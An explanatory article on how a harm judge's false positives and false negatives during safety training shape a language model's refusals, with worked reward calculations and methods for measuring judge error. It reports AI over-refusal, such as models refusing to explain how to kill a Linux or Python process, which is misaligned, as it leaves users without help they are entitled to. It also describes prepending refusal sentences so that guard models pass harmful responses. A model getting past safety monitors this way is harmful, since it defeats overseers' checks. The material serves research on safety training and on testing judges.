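# How errors in judging harm shape a language model's refusals after training

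## What a harm judge does in training

Developers of language models want them to decline some requests, such as one for a working synthesis of methamphetamine, and to answer the rest. During training, a model learns which requests to decline from grades on its responses, but there are too many responses for people to read. A harm judge is a classifier, reward model or suitably prompted large language model whose verdict on harm feeds the reward that the model trains on. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to be safer, and each run produced 76,800 responses. In most runs they used a commercial classifier as the judge, which cost about two dollars a run in the basic set-up.

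Harm judges make mistakes, and a model can learn to repeat them through training. In 2023 several chat models, most prominently Meta's Llama 2, refused innocent questions because of a single word such as "kill". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a reply to someone who wanted to end a Linux process, in which the model refused to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert writes that such refusals have since become less prominent, but they have not gone away. Beam, a model that the AI company Reflection announced in October 2026, complied with 81.5% of the harmless requests in Reflection's own safety test (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

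Over-refusal is the usual name for this failure, in which the trained model declines a request it should have answered. In the opposite failure, under-refusal, the model gives help it should have withheld, such as the methamphetamine recipe. Reflection calls this harmful compliance.

### One question, eight responses

A programmer whose script has hung might ask, "How do I kill a Python process?" A base model, which has only learned to predict text, has little trouble with this question. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports eight responses to almost the same question by Olmo-3-7B-Base, a small open model. None refused, and the first recommended Python's `os.kill` function. If a model made by training this one further refuses the question, it probably learned to refuse during that further training.

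A harm judge can first affect the model during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example responses. For Beam, Reflection gave a model the safety policy and had it write several responses to each request. A judge then discarded responses that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. If the judge wrongly classifies the Python question as harmful, it discards the good answers and keeps the refusals, so the model learns to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of refusals in safety training affects false refusals, includes an example of such a reply: "Killing a Python process is not something I can assist with."

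Reinforcement learning usually comes next. Lambert describes a loop in which the model being trained, called the policy, generates responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights. The policy assigns a probability to each possible response. The reward usually applies to the response as a whole, so a good first paragraph gets no separate reward.

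Suppose that after fine-tuning the model refuses the Python question a quarter of the time. The trainer samples eight responses, as do Lee and colleagues and Kim and Kumar (2026), *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. Six give the command and two refuse. Under Reflection's scoring rule for Beam, a response to a harmless request passes if it answers, and a response to a harmful request passes if it refuses or makes a "pivot" to something safer.

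If the request is labeled "harmless", the six answers each get a reward of 1 and the two refusals get 0. Both research teams use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.75. The answers score +0.25 and the refusals −0.75, so the update makes the answers more likely and the refusals less likely. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the size of these scores but not their signs.) If the same request is labeled "harmful", the average drops to 0.25, the answers score −0.25 and the refusals +0.75, and the update makes the same answers less likely and the same refusals more likely.

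If all eight responses are answers, a wrong label gives each a reward of 0, so none differs from the average and the group provides no training signal. Groups with no signal are common. On one of their two models, Lee and colleagues found them to be 92% of the groups for harmful prompts when the reward was 0 or 1, and 70–75% when it was a probability. Under a 0-or-1 reward, a wrong label can therefore reinforce refusal only if the model already refuses occasionally. If it refuses 1% of the time, about one in thirteen groups of eight contains a refusal. Fine-tuning matters here because it can supply those first refusals.

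One more term enters the update. The trainer maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL is a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of reinforcement learning. Lambert explains the role of β: a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one gives the optimizer more freedom to chase reward. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.001 in their main runs, as do Kim and Kumar. This KL penalty has no information about which verdicts were right. It slows the learning of a mistaken refusal and of a justified one alike, and if fine-tuning has already taught the model to refuse the Python question, the penalty pulls it back towards refusing.

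### Requests, responses and preferences

The worked example assumed a judge that classifies the request. If that judge misclassifies a request, the mistake affects every response to it, because the verdict decides which kind of behaviour is rewarded. The verdict can also come from the set a prompt was drawn from. Lee and colleagues mix prompts from several public collections and use a different reward for each group. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 minus the probability that the response is harmful, and on the others it is 1 minus the probability that the response is a refusal. Kim and Kumar also switch rewards according to the set a prompt came from. A harmless question in the harmful set is a request-level error that checking the classifier will not reveal.

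A second kind of judge reads the response, usually together with the request. Its false positives can be narrower. For example, it may score one explanation of `os.kill` as 90% likely to be harmful, for a reward of 0.1, and pass another that uses the word "terminate". The policy then drifts towards phrasing that passes, and refusals nearly always pass. False negatives reward harmful help. On a test set with human labels, the judge in Lee and colleagues' study confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses and never flagged a harmless one with equal confidence. Confident errors like these push the policy only towards under-refusal.

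A response judge can cause over-refusal even if it makes no errors, because a refusal really is harmless and so gets full marks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team, describes training a small model on harmful prompts only, with a reward of 1 for any response that the team's classifier labelled safe and 0 for the rest. In the model's non-reasoning mode, the refusal rate on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of those refusals were correct, so 96.6% is not an over-refusal rate. But if the figure covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least 135 of the benign ones, even if it refused every harmful one. This can happen without any false positives from the judge. With a reward that also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%.

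Most designs therefore lower the reward for needless refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method for GPT-5, which multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A curt refusal of the Python question is completely safe but useless to the programmer, so the product is close to zero. OpenAI's earlier *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes using a language model to check short statements about the response, such as whether it complies, against the behaviour wanted for that type of request.

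Preference models learn from pairs of responses in which someone marked the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the most common type predicts the probability that a text would be the preferred one. In the standard Bradley-Terry form, response A with score a beats response B with score b with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Such a model errs when it ranks a pair in the wrong order, for example by scoring an apologetic refusal above the correct answer, perhaps because the people who compared responses liked caution. Strictly speaking, this is not a false positive, because the model doesn't classify anything as harmful. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation classifier for harmful prompts and a preference model for harmless and ambiguous ones, and reports a better balance of safety and refusal than with one preference model for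 all prompts. In that arrangement, over-refusal depends heavily on the preference model, since it alone scores the responses to harmless prompts.

### What "false positive" means

For a harm judge, "positive" means "harmful", much as a positive test for a disease means that the patient has it. A false positive is a harmless thing that the judge calls harmful. A false negative is a harmful thing that it calls harmless. With a request judge and Reflection's pass rule, the four cases are these:

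| | Request is in truth harmless | Request is in truth harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge calls it harmful** | False positive: answers lose reward and refusals earn it, a push towards over-refusal | Correct: refusals earn reward |
| **Judge calls it harmless** | Correct: answers earn reward | False negative: answers earn reward and refusals lose it, a push towards under-refusal |

The same grid applies to a response judge, which judges single responses. A false positive takes the reward away from one good answer, and refusals gain only by comparison.

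Research on faulty rewards comes largely from mathematics and programming, where "positive" means "correct". Reflection's report uses the words that way in describing its mathematics training. There, a false negative is a right answer that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Anyone who applies that literature's findings about "false positives" to refusals just by matching the term will get the direction wrong.

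Swapping the terms "false positive" and "false negative" does not fix this. In the worked example, the judge made one false positive, on the request, which denied six good answers the reward they deserved and gave two refusals a reward they did not deserve. In the mathematical vocabulary, those are six false negatives and two false positives. A checker of sums makes the two kinds of error on separate answers, and their rates can be measured separately. The request judge produced both kinds at once, in proportions that depend on how often the model happened to refuse. Describing the reward directly, as "wrongly rewarded" or "wrongly denied reward", and keeping "false positive" and "false negative" for verdicts on harm is safer.

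### Requests with no obvious column

The table works only when we know whether a request is harmful, as we do for the Python question. Kim and Kumar call a request ambiguous if it has both a harmful and a benign reading. For example, "How can I subtly influence someone's actions to get them to follow my wishes?" could come from a manipulative partner or from a junior manager with a stubborn team. *Refuse without Refusal* uses this question as an example of a request to decline, which is one defensible choice.

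A request can be clearly worded and still be dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate uses but its answer could also help someone do harm. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a technical question about the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, answered in full. When the question opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused, although the information requested was the same. Judging by intent therefore led o3 to treat one of the two requests wrongly, whichever response one thinks was right. GPT-5, whose training was based on grades of its output, declined to give the figures and offered general guidance instead, such as following the fire-safety standards and working under a licensed pyrotechnician.

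Judges sometimes disagree about whether text is harmful because they follow different policies. Qwen's classifier has a third label, "controversial", for material whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. The Qwen team also found that public test sets were less consistent with one another about prompts than about responses. Yuan and colleagues describe the intent classifier in their evaluation as leaning conservative. It marked some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious, and these labels would be false positives under some policies but not others.

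### Refusals that the model did not write

A refusal may come from a filter rather than from the model. Many services run a classifier alongside the model that can stop a request or cut off a response. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's page for programmers who use its Claude models, a block by a classifier arrives with the stop reason "refusal", whereas a refusal by the model itself is ordinary text. Filters also have false positives. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the classifier for cyber harm, but that another Claude model will usually answer the same request.

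The same classifier can supply reward during training or filter live output, and the Qwen team offers Qwen3Guard for both uses, with a second version for filtering. If the filter wrongly flags the Python question, it blocks that question while it runs, but changing the threshold can lift the block the same day. If the classifier makes the same error when supplying reward, training can build the refusal into the model's weights. The refusal then remains after the classifier is switched off, and everyone who downloads an open model like Beam gets it too.

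An assessor who counts requests blocked by a filter together with refusals written by the model will blame training for the filter's mistakes. The instructions a company places before every conversation can also cause refusals that are wrongly blamed on training. Lambert cautions that the Linux and Python refusals of 2023 reflected such deployment settings as well as training. An assessor can test for this directly by removing the filter and the instructions and asking the model the same question several times. Repetition matters because a model that refuses a quarter of the time will often answer on the first try.

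## Measuring the judge's errors before training

Before training, a developer can run the harm judge on examples with trusted labels and count its false positives and false negatives separately. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models (classifiers built to detect harm) on up to 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Accuracy, which was 54% for Llama and 68% for OLMo, hides this difference because it combines both kinds of error.

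### Policy, sample and labels

The procedure begins with a written policy that defines harm and specifies whether people should judge the request, the response, or both together. BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, labels each question together with its answer, so a harmful question followed by a refusal counts as safe. Many moderation datasets would label the same pair unsafe because of the question. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked existing labels against a policy, and most of the label changes in its BeaverTails sample resulted from this difference or from mismatched harm categories. A developer who tests a request judge against BeaverTails labels will therefore count some correct judgments of harmful requests as false positives.

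The sample of requests should come from the prompts that the training run will use, and a response judge should be tested on responses from the model about to be trained. A purely random sample wastes most of the labelling effort. Suppose that 98% of the harmless prompts are ordinary and the judge never flags them, while 2% contain an alarming word such as "kill" and the judge flags a tenth of those. The overall false positive rate is only 0.2%, but the judge mislabels one in ten questions like "How do I kill a Python process?" A random sample of 1,000 harmless prompts would contain about 20 of the alarming kind and about two errors.

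Stratified sampling solves this problem. The developer divides the prompts by harm category and difficulty, draws a fixed number from each group, and reports each group's error rate. With 500 prompts from the alarming group, the same judge would make about 50 errors, enough to measure the rate and read through the mistakes. To recover the overall error rate, the developer weights each group's rate by its share of the training prompts and adds the results.

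Several people should then label each item independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled 265,000 question-answer pairs after seeing GPT-4's label and reasoning. This saves reading time and makes the labels more consistent, but it would be a poor way to test GPT-4 as a judge, since people who rely on its reasoning will tend to repeat its mistakes.

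Finally, the judge has to be tested with the same instructions, answer format and threshold it will use in training. Hu reworded the instructions for four models on three benchmarks, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model still leaned towards the same kind of error. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed that leaning in four of the 12.

### How many items are enough

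Suppose the judge makes no errors on 3,000 harmless items. Its false positive rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the test leaves reasonably open, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

If a judge makes no errors on a test set, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3 divided by the number of items. A judge with a perfect score on 3,000 items could therefore still have an error rate of 0.1%, which would mean 100 wrong labels in a training set with 100,000 harmless prompts.

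Individual strata are usually much smaller. Each of Hu's benchmarks has about 100 harmless items, and a judge with no errors on 100 items could still have a false positive rate of 3%. If it makes five errors, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. These formulas also assume that items are independent. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' scores vary across paraphrases of the same text, especially in smaller models, so testing several wordings of each request is useful. If 1,000 requests are each tested in three wordings, the interval should treat each request as one unit, because the 3,000 items are not independent.

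False positives take fewer labels to find than false negatives because they are all among the prompts the judge flagged. Say a judge flags 1,500 of 100,000 training prompts, and people check a random 500 of those and find 100 harmless. The whole set then contains about 300 false positives, which is a false positive rate of roughly 0.3% if nearly all the prompts are harmless. False negatives are scattered among the other 98,500 prompts, so a developer has to look for them in groups of prompts where harmful requests are common.

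Published rates are useful mainly for choosing which judges to test. The four guard models in Hu's study all had lower false positive rates than the 33% average for general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's own policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses come from the difference between its policy and the benchmarks'. A more recent general-purpose model, gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. None of these rates can be assumed to hold for another set of prompts, since even the more balanced models had more false positives on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming wording, than on ordinary dialogues.

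### When a refusal outranks a good answer

A preference model only ranks responses, so the errors to count are cases where it scores a refusal above a good answer to a harmless request, or harmful help above a refusal of a harmful one.

To measure the first error, the developer pairs each good answer with each refusal, scores both, and reports how often the refusal scores higher. Six good answers and two refusals to the Python question make twelve pairs, so if the refusal scores higher in three of them, the ranking error is 25%. The size of the gap also matters because the scores feed into the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a refusal that scores 0.1 points higher than the answer has a 52% chance of being preferred, while one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

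*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of this kind. Its safety section has 740 comparisons. Of these, 250 use harmless questions that contain trigger words, and the reward model should score the answer above the refusal. Another 100 use dangerous requests, for which the refusal should score higher. The table converts the paper's accuracy figures into error rates for five of the reward models.

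| Reward model | Overall safety score | Refusal beats good answer (harmless, trigger words) | Harmful answer beats refusal (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 88.2 | 6.4% | 16% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 83.9 | 9.6% | 18% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 82.6 | 43.2% | 7% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 76.3 | 58.4% | 7% |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.3 | 5.2% | 82% |

The second and third models have nearly the same overall score, yet StableLM scores a needless refusal above a helpful answer more than four times as often. Someone who chose a reward model by its safety score could easily end up with one that teaches a model to over-refuse. Lambert and colleagues had not yet established how well these scores predict how a model trained on the reward behaves, and the models in the table are now old.

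*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original benchmark because a reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones rather than one. The conference version, *RewardEval*, reports that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. Part of that drop probably comes from the format. A model that wins 90% of separate comparisons would win all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent, so the lower scores don't mean that reward models got worse. Here too, readers can learn little about over-refusal from a single safety score unless it is split by whether the request was harmless.

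### Whether a score of 0.8 means 80%

When the reward is calculated from the judge's probability of harm, as in Lee and colleagues' study, the exact probability matters, not just which side of a threshold it falls on. A well-calibrated judge's probabilities match how often items are actually harmful, so about 80% of the items it scores 0.8 are harmful.

The usual test works with confidence, which is the probability the judge gives to whichever label it chose. A harm score of 0.1 is thus a "harmless" verdict with confidence 0.9. The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. For a perfectly calibrated judge the points lie on the diagonal, and for an overconfident one they fall below it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted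 by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin ÷ all items) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an example with 100 verdicts:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06. This judge is somewhat overconfident. The ECE does not measure how many of its 19 wrong verdicts were false positives and how many were false negatives.

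*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of guard models' calibration. It tested nine guards on public benchmarks and found most of them overconfident, with confidence often between 90% and 100%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for any guard was 14.4% when judging requests and 11.4% when judging responses. Calibration also depended on which model had written the responses. On one set of adversarial prompts, Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from a Qwen model and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. Some of these subsets were small, but differences this large are a good reason to test a judge on responses from the model it will train.

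Later figures are somewhat better, although the test sets differ. Hu's four guards averaged 13% on benchmarks with no documented overlap with their training data, against 20.5% for the general-purpose models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average of 8.75% for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, and less reliable confidence for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, although both were among the strongest classifiers in its comparison. It also reports the share of all items that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. This share may be more useful for training, because a confident mistake shifts a probability-based reward by almost the maximum amount.

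A judge can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be a bad choice. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking of Hu's study, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items. Hu therefore also computed ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, which mostly reflects how often that model flags harmless text. It is also worth computing ECE separately for dual-use requests, where calibration may differ again.

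The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that an item is harmful) by a constant T that the developer fits on held-out labelled items. The best T for Llama-3.1-8B was 9, which turns a confidence of 99% into about 62%. Across Hu's general-purpose models, the method cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But it moves no score across 0.5, so the false positives and false negatives at that threshold stay the same. It also keeps the scores in the same order, so a refusal that scored higher than a good answer will still score higher.

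Temperature scaling needs scores with some spread in them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two versions of a guard for text and images. The version that gave only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which scaling reduced to 1.5%. The version that reasoned before deciding put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. The paper studied filtering, but if such scores were used as a reward, they would amount to 0-or-1 verdicts, and more groups of responses would receive identical scores and so give no training signal.

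### Refusal wording as a shortcut

Some errors follow a pattern that an ordinary test set will not expose. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, the dataset built for the guard model WildGuard. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, whatever else the response contains.

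To test this, they added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the beginning of 282 harmful responses, leaving the harmful content in place. For 37.7% of the responses, at least one of three refusal sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences, one of them about the capital of France, did so for only 0.7%. WildGuard had originally judged 67% of the responses harmful, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Fuller refusals had a stronger effect than "I cannot" alone, which changed 4.6% of verdicts.

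Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had the same weakness to a lesser degree, and smaller versions were generally worse than larger ones. Two guards trained on Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe responses, changed their verdicts about as often for the control sentences as for the refusals. This supports the explanation that training data causes the weakness, though the guards also differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining, by suppressing a few internal components. The average failure rate across seven guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

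These errors are false negatives, so using the judge as a training reward would favour responses that open with a refusal and then help anyway. A developer can repeat the test on any response judge in an afternoon by adding refusal sentences to one copy of each known harmful response and neutral sentences to another, then comparing the judge's verdicts.

Another shortcut that can produce false positives is to judge partly the request instead of only the response. Liu and colleagues asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge blank responses to safe and unsafe requests. Llama Guard 3 took this shortcut. It gave the blank response an average probability of being safe of 63% after safe requests and 16% after unsafe ones, although a blank response can't harm anyone. If it also mistook a harmless question for a harmful one, good answers to that question would probably lose reward.

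### Errors that the judge shares with the model

Some of the judge's errors matter more in training than others, but an average error rate weights them all equally. Under a 0-or-1 reward, a wrong label on a request matters only if the model sometimes answers that request and sometimes refuses it. False negatives therefore matter on harmful requests that the model sometimes answers, and false positives matter on harmless requests that it sometimes refuses.

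Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that monitors miss harmful requests more often when the model answers them, which is when a miss matters. The study tested seven monitors, including four guard models, on harmful requests that an open model, Gemma-4-31B, had either refused or answered. Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The model and the monitors apparently rely on some of the same surface features of a request. Karne studied monitors for live traffic, so applying the result to training is an inference, but a request judge built from one of these guard models would have the same blind spots.

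A judge's overall error rate can be much lower than its error rate on the requests where training has something to correct. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100, a judge that catches 95% of the first group and half of the second misses 95 in all, a false negative rate of 9.5%. On the 100 requests the model answers, the rate is 50%. To detect this, testers can sample the starting model several times on each request and measure the judge's errors separately on harmful requests the model sometimes answers and harmless requests it sometimes refuses. Karne did not test harmless requests in this way. The judge and model could plausibly also share false alarms over words like "kill", which this test would reveal.

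Adding a second judge may not help much, because judges tend to miss the same requests. In Karne's study, 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When a request was flagged if either monitor in a pair flagged it, no pair beat the best single monitor with false positives held at 1%.

For the same reason, a second language model is a doubtful substitute for human labels. Hu had gpt-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models agreed with each other slightly more (0.92) than with the benchmark labels (0.89 and 0.87). Shared errors would produce this pattern, but on 150 balanced items the difference is only two to four items, too few to establish that the models share errors.

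### When people disagree about the label

Every rate so far depends on the labels being right. *CourtGuard* reports that BeaverTails annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a question-answer pair was safe. Ji and colleagues compared GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality controllers, the project manager and the researchers on their own dataset, and each pair of groups agreed between 82% and 88% of the time. The project manager and the researchers agreed most, which suggests that closer contact with the policy helps, but even they differed on about one item in eight. Lambert and colleagues cite accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70% for older preference datasets because annotators disagree. A judge that matches one person's labels 85% of the time may therefore be about as good as another person.

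Some labels are plainly wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six items in the safety part of *RewardBench 2*, the fewest of any part. In one, the user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The benchmark marks a refusal on copyright grounds as right and a short piece of fan fiction as wrong, so a reward model is marked down for correctly preferring the fan fiction. Detailed labels are wrong more often than the basic safe-or-unsafe verdict. Five reviewers checked all of *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark made of records of AI agents at work, after automatic filtering. They changed five verdicts and made 165 corrections to details such as the source of the risk. If a dataset is stratified by harm category, a few items will probably be in the wrong stratum.

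When a judge's error rate is low, a few wrong labels can make it look much higher. Suppose that a judge's true false positive rate is 1%, that 2% of the items labelled harmless are really harmful, and that the judge correctly flags 90% of those. The measured false positive rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 2.8%, and nearly two thirds of the apparent false positives are correct verdicts. Reviewers can catch these by rechecking every item where the judge and the label disagree. They should also recheck a random sample of the items where the two agree, because otherwise the corrections can only lower the judge's measured error rates.

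Other disagreements don't come from errors. Suppose three people label 1,000 requests. They all call 800 harmless and 100 harmful, but split on the remaining 100. The judge flags eight of the 800 and 60 of the disputed ones. Its false positive rate on the undisputed requests is 1%. If every disputed request counts as harmless, the rate rises to 68 in 900, or 7.6%. If every one counts as harmful, the rate stays at 1%, but the judge has 40 more false negatives. Scoring the judge only against the majority label would hide this range. It is better to publish the rate on undisputed requests, the results at both extremes, and the disputed requests themselves. For a judge that gives probabilities, a reasonable target is the share of people who called the request harmful, such as 0.67 when two out of three did.

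Adding labellers would give a more precise measure of the disagreement but would not resolve it. The policy's owner has to decide how the model should handle such requests, reword the policy to match, and have the requests labelled again.

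## Calculating the refusal rate that a judge's errors will produce

A trained model may refuse harmless requests at a different rate from the judge's false positive rate. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests, the model may refuse almost none of them or about a tenth, depending on where the errors fall. A short calculation shows why. It assumes that training reaches the best possible balance between reward and KL penalty, so its percentages are predictions for an idealised case, not measurements.

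### From flag rate to refusal rate

Take a group of harmless requests that the model cannot tell apart, such as a hundred ways of asking how to kill a Python process. The flag rate, q, is the share of the group that the judge calls harmful. (If a judge sometimes changes its verdict on the same text, even a single request can have a flag rate between 0 and 1.) Suppose that refusing earns a reward of 1 when the judge flags a request and 0 when it does not, and that answering earns the opposite. The average rewards are then:

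refusing: q

answering: 1 − q

Refusing gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 over answering. This is negative if the judge flags less than half of the group and positive if it flags more than half.

Without a KL penalty, even a tiny gain would decide everything. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* makes this point with two responses that people prefer 51% to 49%. That 2024 paper shows that a model trained only to maximise reward would give the first response every time. The KL penalty prevents this. The policy with the highest average reward after the penalty has a known form, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states and proves:

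new probability of a response = starting probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output, derives the same formula in a few lines of calculus and credits it to Rafailov and colleagues.

To get the refusal rate, add up the new probabilities of all the refusals and divide by the total for all the answers. Z cancels, which leaves the starting odds of refusal multiplied by e^((2q − 1)/β). In logarithms:

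log-odds of refusal after training = log-odds before training + (2q − 1)/β

Suppose β is 0.1 and the model initially refuses 5% of the time, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 19. If the judge flags 60% of the group, the log-odds rise by 0.2/0.1 = 2. This multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, so the refusal rate becomes 7.4/(7.4 + 19), or 28%. The table gives the results for other flag rates and two other values of β.

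| Flag rate (q) | Refusal rate, β = 1 | Refusal rate, β = 0.1 | Refusal rate, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.002% | almost 0% |
| 0.4 | 4.1% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 6.0% | 28% | almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 8.8% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

At β = 0.1, the model ends up refusing far less often than the judge flags when q is 0.4, and more often when q is 0.8. This happens because the model can't distinguish the requests, so it has one refusal rate for the whole group. Correct and mistaken verdicts push that rate in opposite directions, and only the difference between them matters. The model therefore refuses less than it did before training if 40% of the verdicts are false positives, and more if 60% are.

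*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares this effect to a majority vote. The paper studies human preferences, and raters of one well-known dataset disagreed 37% of the time. If much of that disagreement is random, favouring the majority removes noise. The same should hold for harm verdicts as long as most verdicts on a group are right.

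### What β and the starting model change

β determines how sharply the outcome switches. With a starting refusal rate of 5%, the model ends up refusing half the time at a flag rate of 0.65 if β is 0.1, and at 0.515 if β is 0.01. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range for training on human preferences at 0.01 to 0.1. Kim and Kumar trained with 0.001, at which a flag rate of 0.6 would raise the log-odds by 200. No real run gets anywhere near that, so with so small a β the formula is useful mainly for the direction of the change.

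A larger β reduces the effect of both the judge's errors and its correct verdicts. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and working back to β. Suppose a model initially refuses 10% of harmful requests, the judge is always right about them, and the developer wants 90% refused. This requires a β of about 0.23. For harmless requests with a starting refusal rate of 5%, a flag rate of 0.6 then leads to 11% refusals instead of 28%. If the judge flags all of these harmless requests, the model still refuses 81% of them.

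The final refusal rate also depends on the starting rate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same optimum to study models that agree with users' false beliefs, but its result covers any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, including refusal. The change in the refusal rate is proportional to p(1 − p), among other factors, where p is the starting rate, so the rate doesn't change for a request that the model never refuses. With β at 0.1 and a flag rate of 0.8, a starting refusal rate of 0.01% grows to about 4%, and one of 1% grows to 80%.

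Fine-tuning on filtered examples, which often sets this starting rate, amplifies errors much less. Suppose the developer samples responses from a model that refuses 5% of the time and keeps those that pass the judge. If a share q of the refusals and 1 − q of the answers pass, the odds of refusal change by a factor of q/(1 − q). With q at 0.6, refusals make up 7.3% of the remaining examples, and with q at 1, they make up all of them. If the model learns the 7.3% rate and then goes through reinforcement learning with the same judge and β = 0.1, it ends up refusing 37% of the time, compared with 28% without the filtering.

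### Errors spread out and errors concentrated

The refusal rate after training depends on how the judge's false positives are spread across requests, as well as on their average rate. In every row of the next table, the judge wrongly flags 10% of all harmless requests, but the rows differ in how many requests share those errors. As before, β is 0.1 and the model starts out refusing 5% of the time.

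| Where the false positives fall | Flag rate there | Refusal rate there | Over-refusal on all harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests equally | 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| A quarter of requests | 0.4 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| A sixth of requests | 0.6 | 28% | 4.7% |
| An eighth of requests | 0.8 | 95% | 12% |
| A tenth of requests | 1 | 99.9% | 10% |

If the errors are spread evenly, correct verdicts outweigh them, and training removes nearly all over-refusal, including what the model started with. If the errors all fall on the same tenth of requests, that tenth has no correct verdicts to outweigh them, and over-refusal ends up at about 10%.

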